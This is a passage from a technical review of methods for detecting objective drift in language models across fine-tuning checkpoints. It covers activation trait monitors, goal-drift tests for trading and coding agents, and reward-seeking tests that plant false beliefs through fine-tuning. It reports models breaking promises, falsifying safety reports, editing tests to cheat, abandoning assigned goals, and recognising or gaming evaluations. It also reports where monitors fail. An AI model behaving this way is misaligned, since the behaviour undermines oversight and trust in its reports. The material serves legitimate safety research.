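They track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and paired each instruction with 30 questions. They ran these through the model before fine-tuning and recorded the activations of one layer at the last token of the prompt. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

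d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

At each checkpoint k, the researchers average the same layer's activations over 115 ordinary prompts to get h_k. The drift along a trait's direction d is (h_k − h₀)·d, where h₀ is the average before fine-tuning. Dividing by the length of h₀ makes the drift comparable across models. This gives seven numbers per checkpoint without generating any text.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. Nghiem and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The calibration data came from 48 fine-tuning runs on insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths, and a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests. All the runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights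 fixed.

### What counted as misaligned

To label a checkpoint, the researchers asked it 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. They left out refusals, unrelated code and incoherent text. They labeled a checkpoint dangerous (the positive case) if more than 6% of the remaining answers scored below 30. With all 72 answers included, the threshold falls between four and five low-scoring answers, so one answer can change the label. A checkpoint with a true rate of 6% would typically have a measured rate between about 3% and 9%, so labels near the threshold are unreliable.

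Nghiem and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the same answers for the final checkpoints. The two judges sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was misaligned (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69), but they agreed on the label for each of the 36 checkpoints.

The main test used 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from 36 runs on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. The monitor's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.989. AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms. All five false alarms were in runs that later became dangerous.

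| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of change in the calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Main axis of trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total size of activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

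The size of the activation change already ranks checkpoints well. One reason is that the only harmless dataset in this test, the number sequences, barely changed the models, so a monitor could do well just by separating models that had changed a lot from those that had not.

That explanation can't fully account for the results of a further experiment. The team trained some models on reckless stories about extreme sports and others on safe stories written for the same prompts. In Llama, the safe stories caused 72% as much trait drift as the reckless ones, yet the monitor missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, also did much worse in the main test, missing 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

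Still, the trait names may not literally describe what changed in the model. A monitor using only the honesty direction missed just 2.8%, and the most useful traits differed between models. A fall along the honesty direction is evidence of misalignment in these runs but doesn't establish that the model has become less honest.

The monitor also gave little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged 16 at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test, four earlier and four later. Its advantage is that it costs less to run.

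### When the calibration no longer fits

Two of the three new datasets resembled the calibration data, which had included bad medical advice. Both consisted of harmful advice, some of it medical. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all harmful advice from a larger calibration set, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%, but by then three of the four models had almost no dangerous examples left to learn from.

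When the training method changed from LoRA to full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.93) but missed 22% of the dangerous ones. Activations reached their maximum shift within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though recalibrating on that model reduced the miss rate to 16%.

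The monitor performed worst on models that were already misaligned before the run began. It never raised an alarm for them, presumably because it measures change from the starting point and these models had little room to become more misaligned.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow training may also make activations unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models trained on narrow topics such as false facts about baking. For each model, they averaged the change in activations that fine-tuning caused on the first five tokens of random web pages. When they added this average change to the model's activations as it wrote, it produced text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated prompts.

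The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked what each model had been trained to do. The agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases with five questions to the models. It did so in only 39% of cases without the activation results, even with 50 questions.

Six of the 33 models were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports data. Nghiem and colleagues use the same three kinds of data and two of the same starting models.

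Minder and colleagues suggest that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a theme, so the model can reduce its loss by always representing that theme. Removing that representation from the activations made models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably name the topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

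This makes the AUROC of 0.989 a poor guide to how well the monitor would work in ordinary post-training, which mixes many kinds of data. The extreme-sports experiment shows that the monitor responds to more than the topic, but every dangerous example also shared a theme of recklessness. A better test would mix harmful advice with ordinary chat data, keep the runs that still produce misaligned models, and apply the existing monitor without recalibrating it.

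### From traits to a reward

The trait measurements are less like a reward than the stances are. Nghiem and colleagues record activations before the model answers, so the seven numbers are measurements of the checkpoint, not scores for anything it might do.

Researchers could obtain a reward by measuring the seven traits on whole answers, always using the model from before fine-tuning. They could then infer how much weight each checkpoint gives to each trait by comparing its answers with the reference model's, as Bou and colleagues do with a much longer list of features. Each checkpoint would have a reward with seven weights, and a reward distance could compare these rewards. But this would require generating many answers, which the monitor was designed to avoid. It would also miss any change in objective that the seven traits cannot express, such as a new preference for one company's products.

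Without a reward, the monitor can only estimate how often a checkpoint will give bad answers to one set of questions. It cannot show which answers the model has come to prefer, or how much would be lost if the model acted on those preferences. It also has no equivalent of canonicalisation, so checkpoints with the same amount of drift can behave differently. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis of trait drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%.

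## Tests of what agents pursue

A model's opinions and activations are indirect evidence of its objective. A more direct test puts the model in a situation where two goals require different actions and records what it does. Goal drift tests measure how well an agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps) keeps to a goal in its instructions. Reward-seeking tests measure whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects to score well. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, ran a reward-seeking test on four checkpoints of one training run and found a large change.

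### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a fictional investment fund. They used the system prompt, an agent's standing instructions, to give each agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited only one goal. At every time step, which represented three months, the agent received new prices and traded through simulated tools.

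In one setting, news articles and emails argued for the other goal over 30 steps but never ordered the agent to change. In another, called goal switching, the agent first pursued profit for up to 64 steps as a means to its main goal of cutting emissions. It then had to notice that the fund had reached its target, sell the high-emission stocks and spend 10 steps minimising emissions. A third setting combined the two.

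The study scores drift in two ways, each time comparing the test run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no earlier goal:

drift through action = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent spends on stocks suited to its assigned goal, and ψ is the share of the final portfolio in stocks suited to the temporary goal. An agent that spends 80% of its budget on the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure has a score of 0.2 for drift through action.

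The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random seeds. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift through action under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. A firmer prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all of this drift.

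Goal switching was harder, even with the firmer prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing the temporary goal for only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell a few old stocks. Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action.

Arike and colleagues suggest that the main cause of drift is pattern-matching, where an agent repeats the behaviour that already fills its context. They first replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Most models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions is probably not the main cause. They then kept the user messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with a nonsense sentence. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that drifted most in the original test also tended to drift most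 in this one. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

The nonsense experiment also shows a weakness in the scores. An agent that copied the nonsense would buy and sell nothing, so it would score nearly the maximum on both measures even if it weren't pursuing any other goal.

The researchers set negative differences to zero for each seed before averaging, which also creates a noise floor. If φ had the same average in the baseline and the test but varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average drift score would be about 0.03 instead of 0. A model that traded more erratically would have a higher score.

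### What later tests changed

Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did too well on it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this problem by testing seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of them drifted noticeably in 30 steps under pressure to abandon the profit goal and with an even firmer prompt.

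The newer models were less reliable when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues gave them the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer goal-switching version, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

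The team also changed the drift score, so that an agent could recover:

drift at step t = ½ − ½ × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

This score equals the share of the budget spent on the wrong stocks plus half the share left unspent. An agent that does nothing now scores 0.5, so an intermediate score can still come from either a partial change of goal or a failure to act.

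The score in a second environment is similarly ambiguous. Agents ordered an emergency-room queue with instructions to put insured patients first, while messages urged them to go by medical need. The score is the fraction of possible ordering errors that the agent made. If need is unrelated to insurance, an agent that sorts purely by need would get about half the insured–uninsured pairs wrong, as would one that sorts at random.

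In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had coding agents complete 12 tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite. They tested each conflict in both directions. Under a rule to skip repeated security checks for speed, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose to 100% by the ninth task. When the rule required the checks and the comments favoured speed, the model showed little drift.

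Even without any pressure, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke a rule to write passwords directly into the code, but a second model that looked for deliberate violations did not find the same pattern. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may have failed to follow the rule rather than deliberately broken it.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests 13 models and reports both how often agents drift and their success rate conditional on compliance. The second measure is meant to separate safety from a collapse in ability. A model that can't use its tools may never exceed its permissions, but that is weak evidence about its goals.

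The term "goal drift" has also broadened. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for cases where a temporary subgoal takes over the whole task, such as when a checking agent keeps rejecting correct work. Scores from studies that define the term differently are not comparable.

### Repeating the test at each checkpoint

In all these studies, the weights stay fixed and only the context changes, whereas objective drift is a change between checkpoints. Drift within a run and drift between checkpoints can occur separately. For example, every checkpoint might give in to the same emails after the same number of steps, which would be drift within each run but not between checkpoints.

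Researchers could repeat the trading test at every checkpoint with the same seeds, messages and prompt. They should also start each checkpoint from the same transcript, as Menon and colleagues did. Otherwise, a small difference in the first few trades would give the checkpoints different patterns to copy, and the difference could become large in later trades.

The choice of baseline also affects the score. Suppose an early checkpoint spends 95% of its budget on the right stocks in the baseline condition and 85% under pressure, while a later one spends 70% and 65%. If each is compared with its own baseline, the score falls from 0.10 to 0.05, although the later checkpoint follows its goal less closely in both conditions. Comparing both with the early checkpoint's baseline gives the later one a score of 0.30.

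Even then, the test measures how firmly a model holds to a goal given in its prompt. Arike and colleagues say they did not study goals acquired in training. Testing both directions, as Saebo and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring those. For example, if an early checkpoint breaks a convenience rule and a security rule 30% of the time each, and a later one breaks them 60% and 5% of the time, the average rises only from 30% to 32.5%. But the difference between the two rates grows from 0 to 55 percentage points, which suggests that the later model favours security over convenience.

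### Separating the grader from the developer

A grader is whatever scores a model's output, such as a program that checks answers in training or a monitor in deployment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one act the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want.

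They did this by fine-tuning two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described an OpenAI grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and OpenAI leaders who want ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents reversed the two preferences. They never showed an AI model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

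grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

Including the leaders' preference matters because, in early experiments that stated only one party's preference at a time, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. When the two stated preferences are opposed, a model that switches to comprehensions for the grader is going against the leaders' wishes.

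Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified the models trained to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leaders. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader instead, which the researchers attribute to its weak training. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. That version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

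### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers used all six possible pairs of the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. With three coding styles and both directions for each pair, this required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all.

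Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of its three opponents tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, there was only a 17% probability that the gap between the grader and the user had grown.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. To finish a task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then use it anyway. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the first and last checkpoints broke the promise. For the coding results, the researchers use log-odds, defined as log(p/(1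 − p)) for a rate p, because rates near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to those limits.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

A test in which the model could falsify safety reports showed the same pattern.

The grader gap may also have risen because the late checkpoint was better at using what it had read, since it mentioned the invented preferences more often in its reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the coding answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still rose. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the check is weak. Differences in reasoning length did not explain the rise.

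Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, so the reported uncertainty also covers only the sampling of answers. Five repeats of one setting on a smaller model gave final rates within 4 points of each other, a spread far smaller than a change from 16 to 78 points. However, the repeats shared most of their documents.

Højmark and colleagues list several limitations. The method cannot show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It compares only the parties in the documents, so some other influence could matter more than the grader. A gap of zero might mean only that the documents failed to change the model's behaviour. The results mostly come from short programming tasks, and the upward trend comes from a single training run. The researchers also have to assume that fine-tuning on the documents changed only the intended beliefs.

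They add that flaws in the documents cannot explain changes between checkpoints. This is too strong, since training could make a document about graders more believable and one about company leaders less so. To check for this, they asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were. The late checkpoint's ratings were slightly lower for every party, which they regard as weak evidence.

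*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, rather than only after deployment.

### When a model recognises the test

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far fewer resources. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, the late checkpoint no longer looked more reward-seeking than the early one, and in some versions it looked less so. They mainly attribute this to the late checkpoint reasoning more about what the test might be for. It was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink the gap whatever the model's objective.

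A cue that suggests a test can reverse the result. When the user's message contained the conflicting preferences, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over OpenAI's leaders by 19. After the researchers added a one-line tag prompting the model to think about being tested, it favoured users over the grader by 5 points and OpenAI's leaders over the grader by 9.

How often a model recognizes that it is being tested also changes during training, which makes recognition a particular problem for comparing checkpoints. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that over the same o3 run, the share of alignment-test answers in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the falsified-reports test, the model reasoned more about oversight,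 although the length of its reasoning hardly changed.

Safety training later cut such reasoning in that test from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had learned to reason about oversight without writing that reasoning down.

The trend can also reverse between training stages. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave checkpoints of Olmo 3 the same 444 prompts from safety tests. Mentions of being tested were rare during pretraining, much more common after SFT, much less common after DPO, and then increasingly common during RLVR. The training data partly explain this. On prompts common to both datasets, 21% of the SFT answers mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred DPO answers.

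The effect on behaviour is less clear. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite an earlier finding that models mention a test in 3–6% of answers, and that they refuse harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers. Even at the upper end of both ranges, that would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one point. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one study it reviews, open models' statements that they were being tested had little causal effect on their behaviour. In another, such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

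Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents a model trained to show through a marker that it recognises a test, without mentioning this recognition in its reasoning. Researchers can use such a model to check whether their methods detect unstated recognition.

### How reward distances compare

The main advantage of behavioural tests is that they need no reward function and no assumption about how a model chooses. Their results are also easy to understand. A rise in broken promises from 40% to 87% clearly means behaviour got worse, whereas a reward distance does not show whether behaviour improved or worsened.

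A test score can rise because a model has become more decisive about preferences it already had. If choices follow the exponential rule, halving β doubles every log-odds, including the grader gap, but a reward distance ignores this change. In the o3 results, multiplying the early checkpoint's log-odds by 5.6 reproduces the late checkpoint's gap, but it also predicts promise-breaking rates of 9% under one belief and less than 1% under the other. The actual rates were 87% and 9%, so the late checkpoint was not just a more decisive version of the early one.

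The same four rates give a rough reward distance. The calculation treats the two beliefs about the grader as two situations, and breaking or keeping the promise as the actions in each. If the reference model gives both actions equal probability, the Pearson distance between the early and late checkpoints is 0.49. With about 300 answers per rate, two repeats of the early measurement would usually be less than 0.14 apart due to sampling error. The distance is based on one kind of task, and each checkpoint's reward combines results from two fine-tuned copies.

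A behavioural test can't detect differences in situations it leaves out, and a reward distance can miss those outside its coverage distribution, as EPIC did with the Mirage reward. Implicit rewards can, however, reveal preferences too weak to appear in a few hundred test runs. This is harder with models that reason before they answer. The probability of an answer then depends on the reasoning the model writes first, so researchers would have to average over many samples of reasoning, which removes much of the advantage.

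Test recognition can also affect reward distances. An implicit reward can score an answer that someone else wrote, but the model's probabilities still depend on the prompt. If the prompt looks like a test, the reward describes how the model behaves when tested. Realistic prompts may help with both methods. In the Olmo 3 study, the safety test with the most realistic prompts was the one where the model least often mentioned being tested.

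With both methods, a loss of ability can also look like a change of objective. Behavioural tests can at least include a control for this, such as asking the trading agent to sell its old stocks when no goal conflicts with the request. If the agent can't do that, its failure to sell them in the main test is not evidence about its objective.

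## A worked plan for twenty checkpoints of one language model

This plan is an illustration with assumed sizes, speeds and prices, and nobody appears to have run it. It follows an 8-billion-parameter model through 20 fine-tuning checkpoints, using value-adjusted levelling (VAL) and implicit rewards relative to the first checkpoint. The computing would take about four hours on one AI accelerator chip. Establishing that a measured distance is neither noise nor a gain in skill would take much more work.

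### From prompts to distances

Researchers first need 1,000 states, meaning unfinished texts that could continue in more than one way. They could get these by having the first checkpoint answer 200 prompts and cutting each answer at five places. *TPPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason, also evaluates text at fixed relative positions in each answer. The prompts should offer choices the model can easily carry out, such as whether to correct a user's mistake. The answers should usually finish within 500 tokens, because shaping cancels only if the text ends.

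If the model reasons before answering, some prompts should be run with reasoning off. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful, and tested whether the model declined resources and access it didn't need. The model declined 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained on correct answers when reasoning was on, and 30.4 points less often when it was off.

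At each state, the researchers pick four next tokens. They could average the probabilities from the first and last checkpoints and take the top four, which would include tokens that are likely only under the last checkpoint. They then sample eight continuations from the first checkpoint after each token. *VinePPO* (2024) samples continuations in the same way during training. A language model can restart from any text, so the average outcome of sampled continuations is an unbiased estimate of that text's value.

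Every checkpoint then scores the same 32,000 continuations, which means computing the probability it would have given to each token. For checkpoint k, the value of token a in state s is

Q_k(s, a) = log(π_k(a|s)/π₁(a|s)) + the average of log(π_k(y|sa)/π₁(y|sa)) over the eight continuations y

Strictly, VAL would now subtract V_k(s), the average over all next tokens weighted by the first checkpoint's probabilities. Subtracting the plain average of the four chosen tokens is simpler and removes the same shaping, but the regret theorems no longer apply exactly. Subtracting the plain average also makes the canonical rewards average zero, which Skalse and colleagues require before the Pearson distance can replace a STARC distance.

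Each checkpoint now has 4,000 numbers, and the distance between two checkpoints is the Pearson distance between their two sets of numbers. The first checkpoint is the reference model, so its numbers are all zero, which leaves 19 usable rewards and 171 pairs. Every step before the distance only adds and subtracts log-probabilities, so researchers can switch to another reference model later without scoring the checkpoints again. If they score the base model and use it as the reference, the first checkpoint also gets a usable reward.

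The stored scores also give an estimate of the KL divergence with almost no extra computation. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) scored fixed pairs of prompts and answers with each of 552 models in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. They show that the KL divergence between two models is roughly half the variance of their log-ratio on such pairs, provided both models are close to whatever produced the answers.

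All twenty checkpoints need to run at the same numerical precision and on the same server. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) found that storing a model's weights in 8 bits changed the model by a median of 0.44 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.40 for fine-tuning. Comparing an 8-bit checkpoint with an uncompressed one could therefore produce a change as large as the one researchers are looking for.

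### Computing time and price

The continuations contain 1,000 × 4 × 8 × 500 = 16 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes two operations per parameter, so scoring the continuations takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per checkpoint. An accelerator sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 11 minutes. If the prompts and partial answers average 500 tokens, reading each one once adds 3% to that time, but software that rereads them for every continuation would double it.

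Writing text is slower than scoring it because the model produces one token at a time. The table assumes that writing runs at a quarter of the speed of scoring, that an accelerator costs $3 an hour, and that a judge with 70 billion parameters reads each answer in the behavioural probes.

| Method | Work per checkpoint | Hours for 20 checkpoints | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distance and KL | Score 32,000 continuations (written once) | 4.3 | $13 |
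| Behavioural probe of the same size | Write and judge 32,000 answers | 45 | $136 |
| Smaller behavioural probe | Write and judge 790 answers | 1.1 | $3 |
| Trait monitor | Read 115 prompts of 100 tokens | 0.003 | 1 cent |

Writing the answers for the probe of the same size takes 14 hours, and judging them takes 31. But a probe can be smaller. The smaller one has 790 answers per model, the same number as in *A Calibrated Instrument*, which asked each model 395 questions twice, and it would be cheaper than the reward distance. The trait monitor's price leaves out calibration, which Nghiem and colleagues describe as its main cost. Price is therefore a weak argument for reward distances, which are worth using only if they detect something the cheaper methods miss.

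### How noise imitates drift

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of what follows a token. Suppose that each reward's estimation noise is independent and has a quarter of the variance of the true values. The estimates of two identical rewards then have a correlation of 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8 and a distance of √(0.2/2) = 0.32. Estimation noise alone can therefore produce a large distance, as with STARC's estimates for the simulated robot arm.

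Eight continuations may also be far too few, because each total sums up to 500 log-ratios and may vary widely after the same token. If the standard deviation of these totals is 1.4 times that of the tokens' true values, averaging eight continuations reduces the noise variance to about a quarter of the variance of the true values. If it is five times, two identical rewards with independent noise appear 0.62 apart with eight continuations, and reducing the noise variance to a quarter would take 100 continuations and more than two hours per checkpoint. A pilot on 50 states would show which case applies.

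Researchers could reduce the noise with less computation by replacing the sampled token's log-ratio at each position with the average log-ratio over every possible token, weighted by the first checkpoint's probabilities. The pass that scores the text already computes these probabilities, but the first checkpoint has to run alongside each later one, which doubles the computation.

Using the same continuations for every checkpoint removes the false distance between identical rewards, since identical models give identical scores to the same text. But shared noise, like the shared length preference described earlier, can hide a real change, for example if both checkpoints give low scores to the same clumsy sentences.

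A split-half correction deals with both errors. The researchers divide the eight continuations into two sets of four and estimate each checkpoint's reward separately from each set. The correlation between a checkpoint's two estimates is that checkpoint's reliability. To compare two checkpoints, they correlate one's estimate from the first set with the other's from the second, then divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

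In the example with noise of a quarter, each half has a reliability of 0.67. If the true correlation is 0.9, the correlation across halves is 0.6. Dividing by 0.67 recovers 0.9, which corresponds to a distance of 0.22. With independent noise and no correction, the distance would be 0.37. The corrected correlation can exceed 1 by chance, and it is unstable when reliability is low. The first few checkpoints are most likely to have these problems because they have barely moved from the reference.

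Error bars should come from resampling whole prompts, because the five states cut from one answer are not independent. In *A Calibrated Instrument*, correlation between paraphrases of one question increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold.

Repeating training with different random seeds measures another source of variation. Kishino and colleagues found that seven pretraining runs of a 410-million-parameter model ended about 0.1 bits per byte apart, while neighbouring checkpoints late in pretraining were 0.01 to 0.05 apart. Differences between seeds matter when researchers want to attribute drift to a dataset, but they are no reason to dismiss drift in the model a developer intends to release, even if another seed would have avoided it.

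### Setting an alarm threshold

Researchers should set the alarm threshold using runs in which the objective did not change. If they tested 19 independent distances, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 62%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found this problem with standard drift detectors, several of which raised frequent alarms when nothing had changed. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests, known as a Bonferroni correction, greatly reduced the false alarms but made some detectors less sensitive.

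Researchers can set a better threshold by fine-tuning the model 19 times on harmless data, recording the largest distance in each run, and using the highest of the 19. If a new run is harmless and otherwise comparable, its largest distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. With five harmless runs, the chance is 1 in 6. This method accounts for the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, but scoring the 19 runs takes about 68 hours in addition to the training.

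The early checkpoints of the run under test make a poor baseline. Stances in the study by Bhatia and colleagues shifted mostly at the start of fine-tuning, so a baseline from that period would include the drift as normal variation. One detector in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studied drift within conversations, had a similar problem. It could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34.

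The same study also shows that even a carefully set threshold may detect little. It set thresholds on 2,000 randomly reordered datasets and checked them on another 2,000, but in one test the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes. In another test, the conversations that were supposed to be stable deteriorated on their own, so for one measure most detector settings had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. Researchers must therefore check that the runs they assume are harmless actually are.

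A small change in an alarm's threshold can cause many more errors. Nghiem and colleagues tested an alarm that triggered when the estimated probability of danger exceeded 50%. On long runs, it caught every dangerous checkpoint and had few false alarms. With a threshold of 40%, it would have flagged a quarter of the harmless Qwen checkpoints, and with a threshold of 60%, it would have missed 26% of the dangerous Llama checkpoints.

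If no alarm goes off, researchers should report the smallest drift they could have detected. *A Calibrated Instrument* puts this at 2.8 standard errors, for an 80% chance of detection with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the corrected correlation has a standard error of 0.02, the smallest detectable fall is 0.056, which corresponds to a distance of 0.17. A fairly large distance can therefore go undetected even when the correlation is estimated precisely. Halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts.

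### The first checkpoint, the previous one or a target

Measuring each checkpoint's distance from the first shows total drift, but requires the base model's scores. Measuring from the previous checkpoint shows when a sudden change happened, but can miss a slow one. For example, if every checkpoint is 0.05 from the one before, the changes might never trigger an alarm. The distance between the first and last checkpoints would depend on how those 19 steps combine.

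| How the rewards move | Correlation between one step and the next | Distance from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| They fluctuate around a fixed reward | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| Each step goes in an unrelated direction | 0 | 0.21 |
| Every step turns the same way | Almost 1 | 0.81 |

A Pearson distance of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 5.7 degrees between two rewards. If all nineteen steps between checkpoints turn the reward by this angle in the same direction, the last reward is 109 degrees from the first. This is past 90 degrees, where two rewards are unrelated, and towards the opposite of the first reward.

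The middle column gives an early warning of drift. To compute it, researchers use the previous checkpoint as each checkpoint's reference model, so that the implicit reward describes only the latest step. They then correlate that reward with the previous step's reward. A positive correlation over several checkpoints means that small steps are adding up. The two estimates should again come from separate halves of the continuations, because shared noise can also produce a correlation.

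Pretraining results suggest that KL divergence from the first checkpoint often grows more slowly than the number of steps. If each step went in an unrelated direction, the divergence after 19 steps would be about 19 times that of one step. Kishino and colleagues measured much slower growth late in the pretraining of five models. At their rates, the divergence would be only 1.6 to 2.6 times as large. The weights kept moving while the models' outputs stayed in a small region. Fine-tuning pushes a model in a chosen direction, so divergence may grow differently there.

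To judge whether a change was good or bad, researchers need a target reward that represents what the developers want. They could have a reward model score the 32,000 continuations and average its scores after each token, as the plan does with log-ratios. A falling distance to the target would mean that the checkpoint's preferences are moving towards it, at least on what the target covers.

The plan should also include measuring how far random rewards are from the target, because this can differ from the theoretical 0.71. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, this distance was typically 0.65 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.74 on the locomotion and control tasks.

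### A test with planted changes

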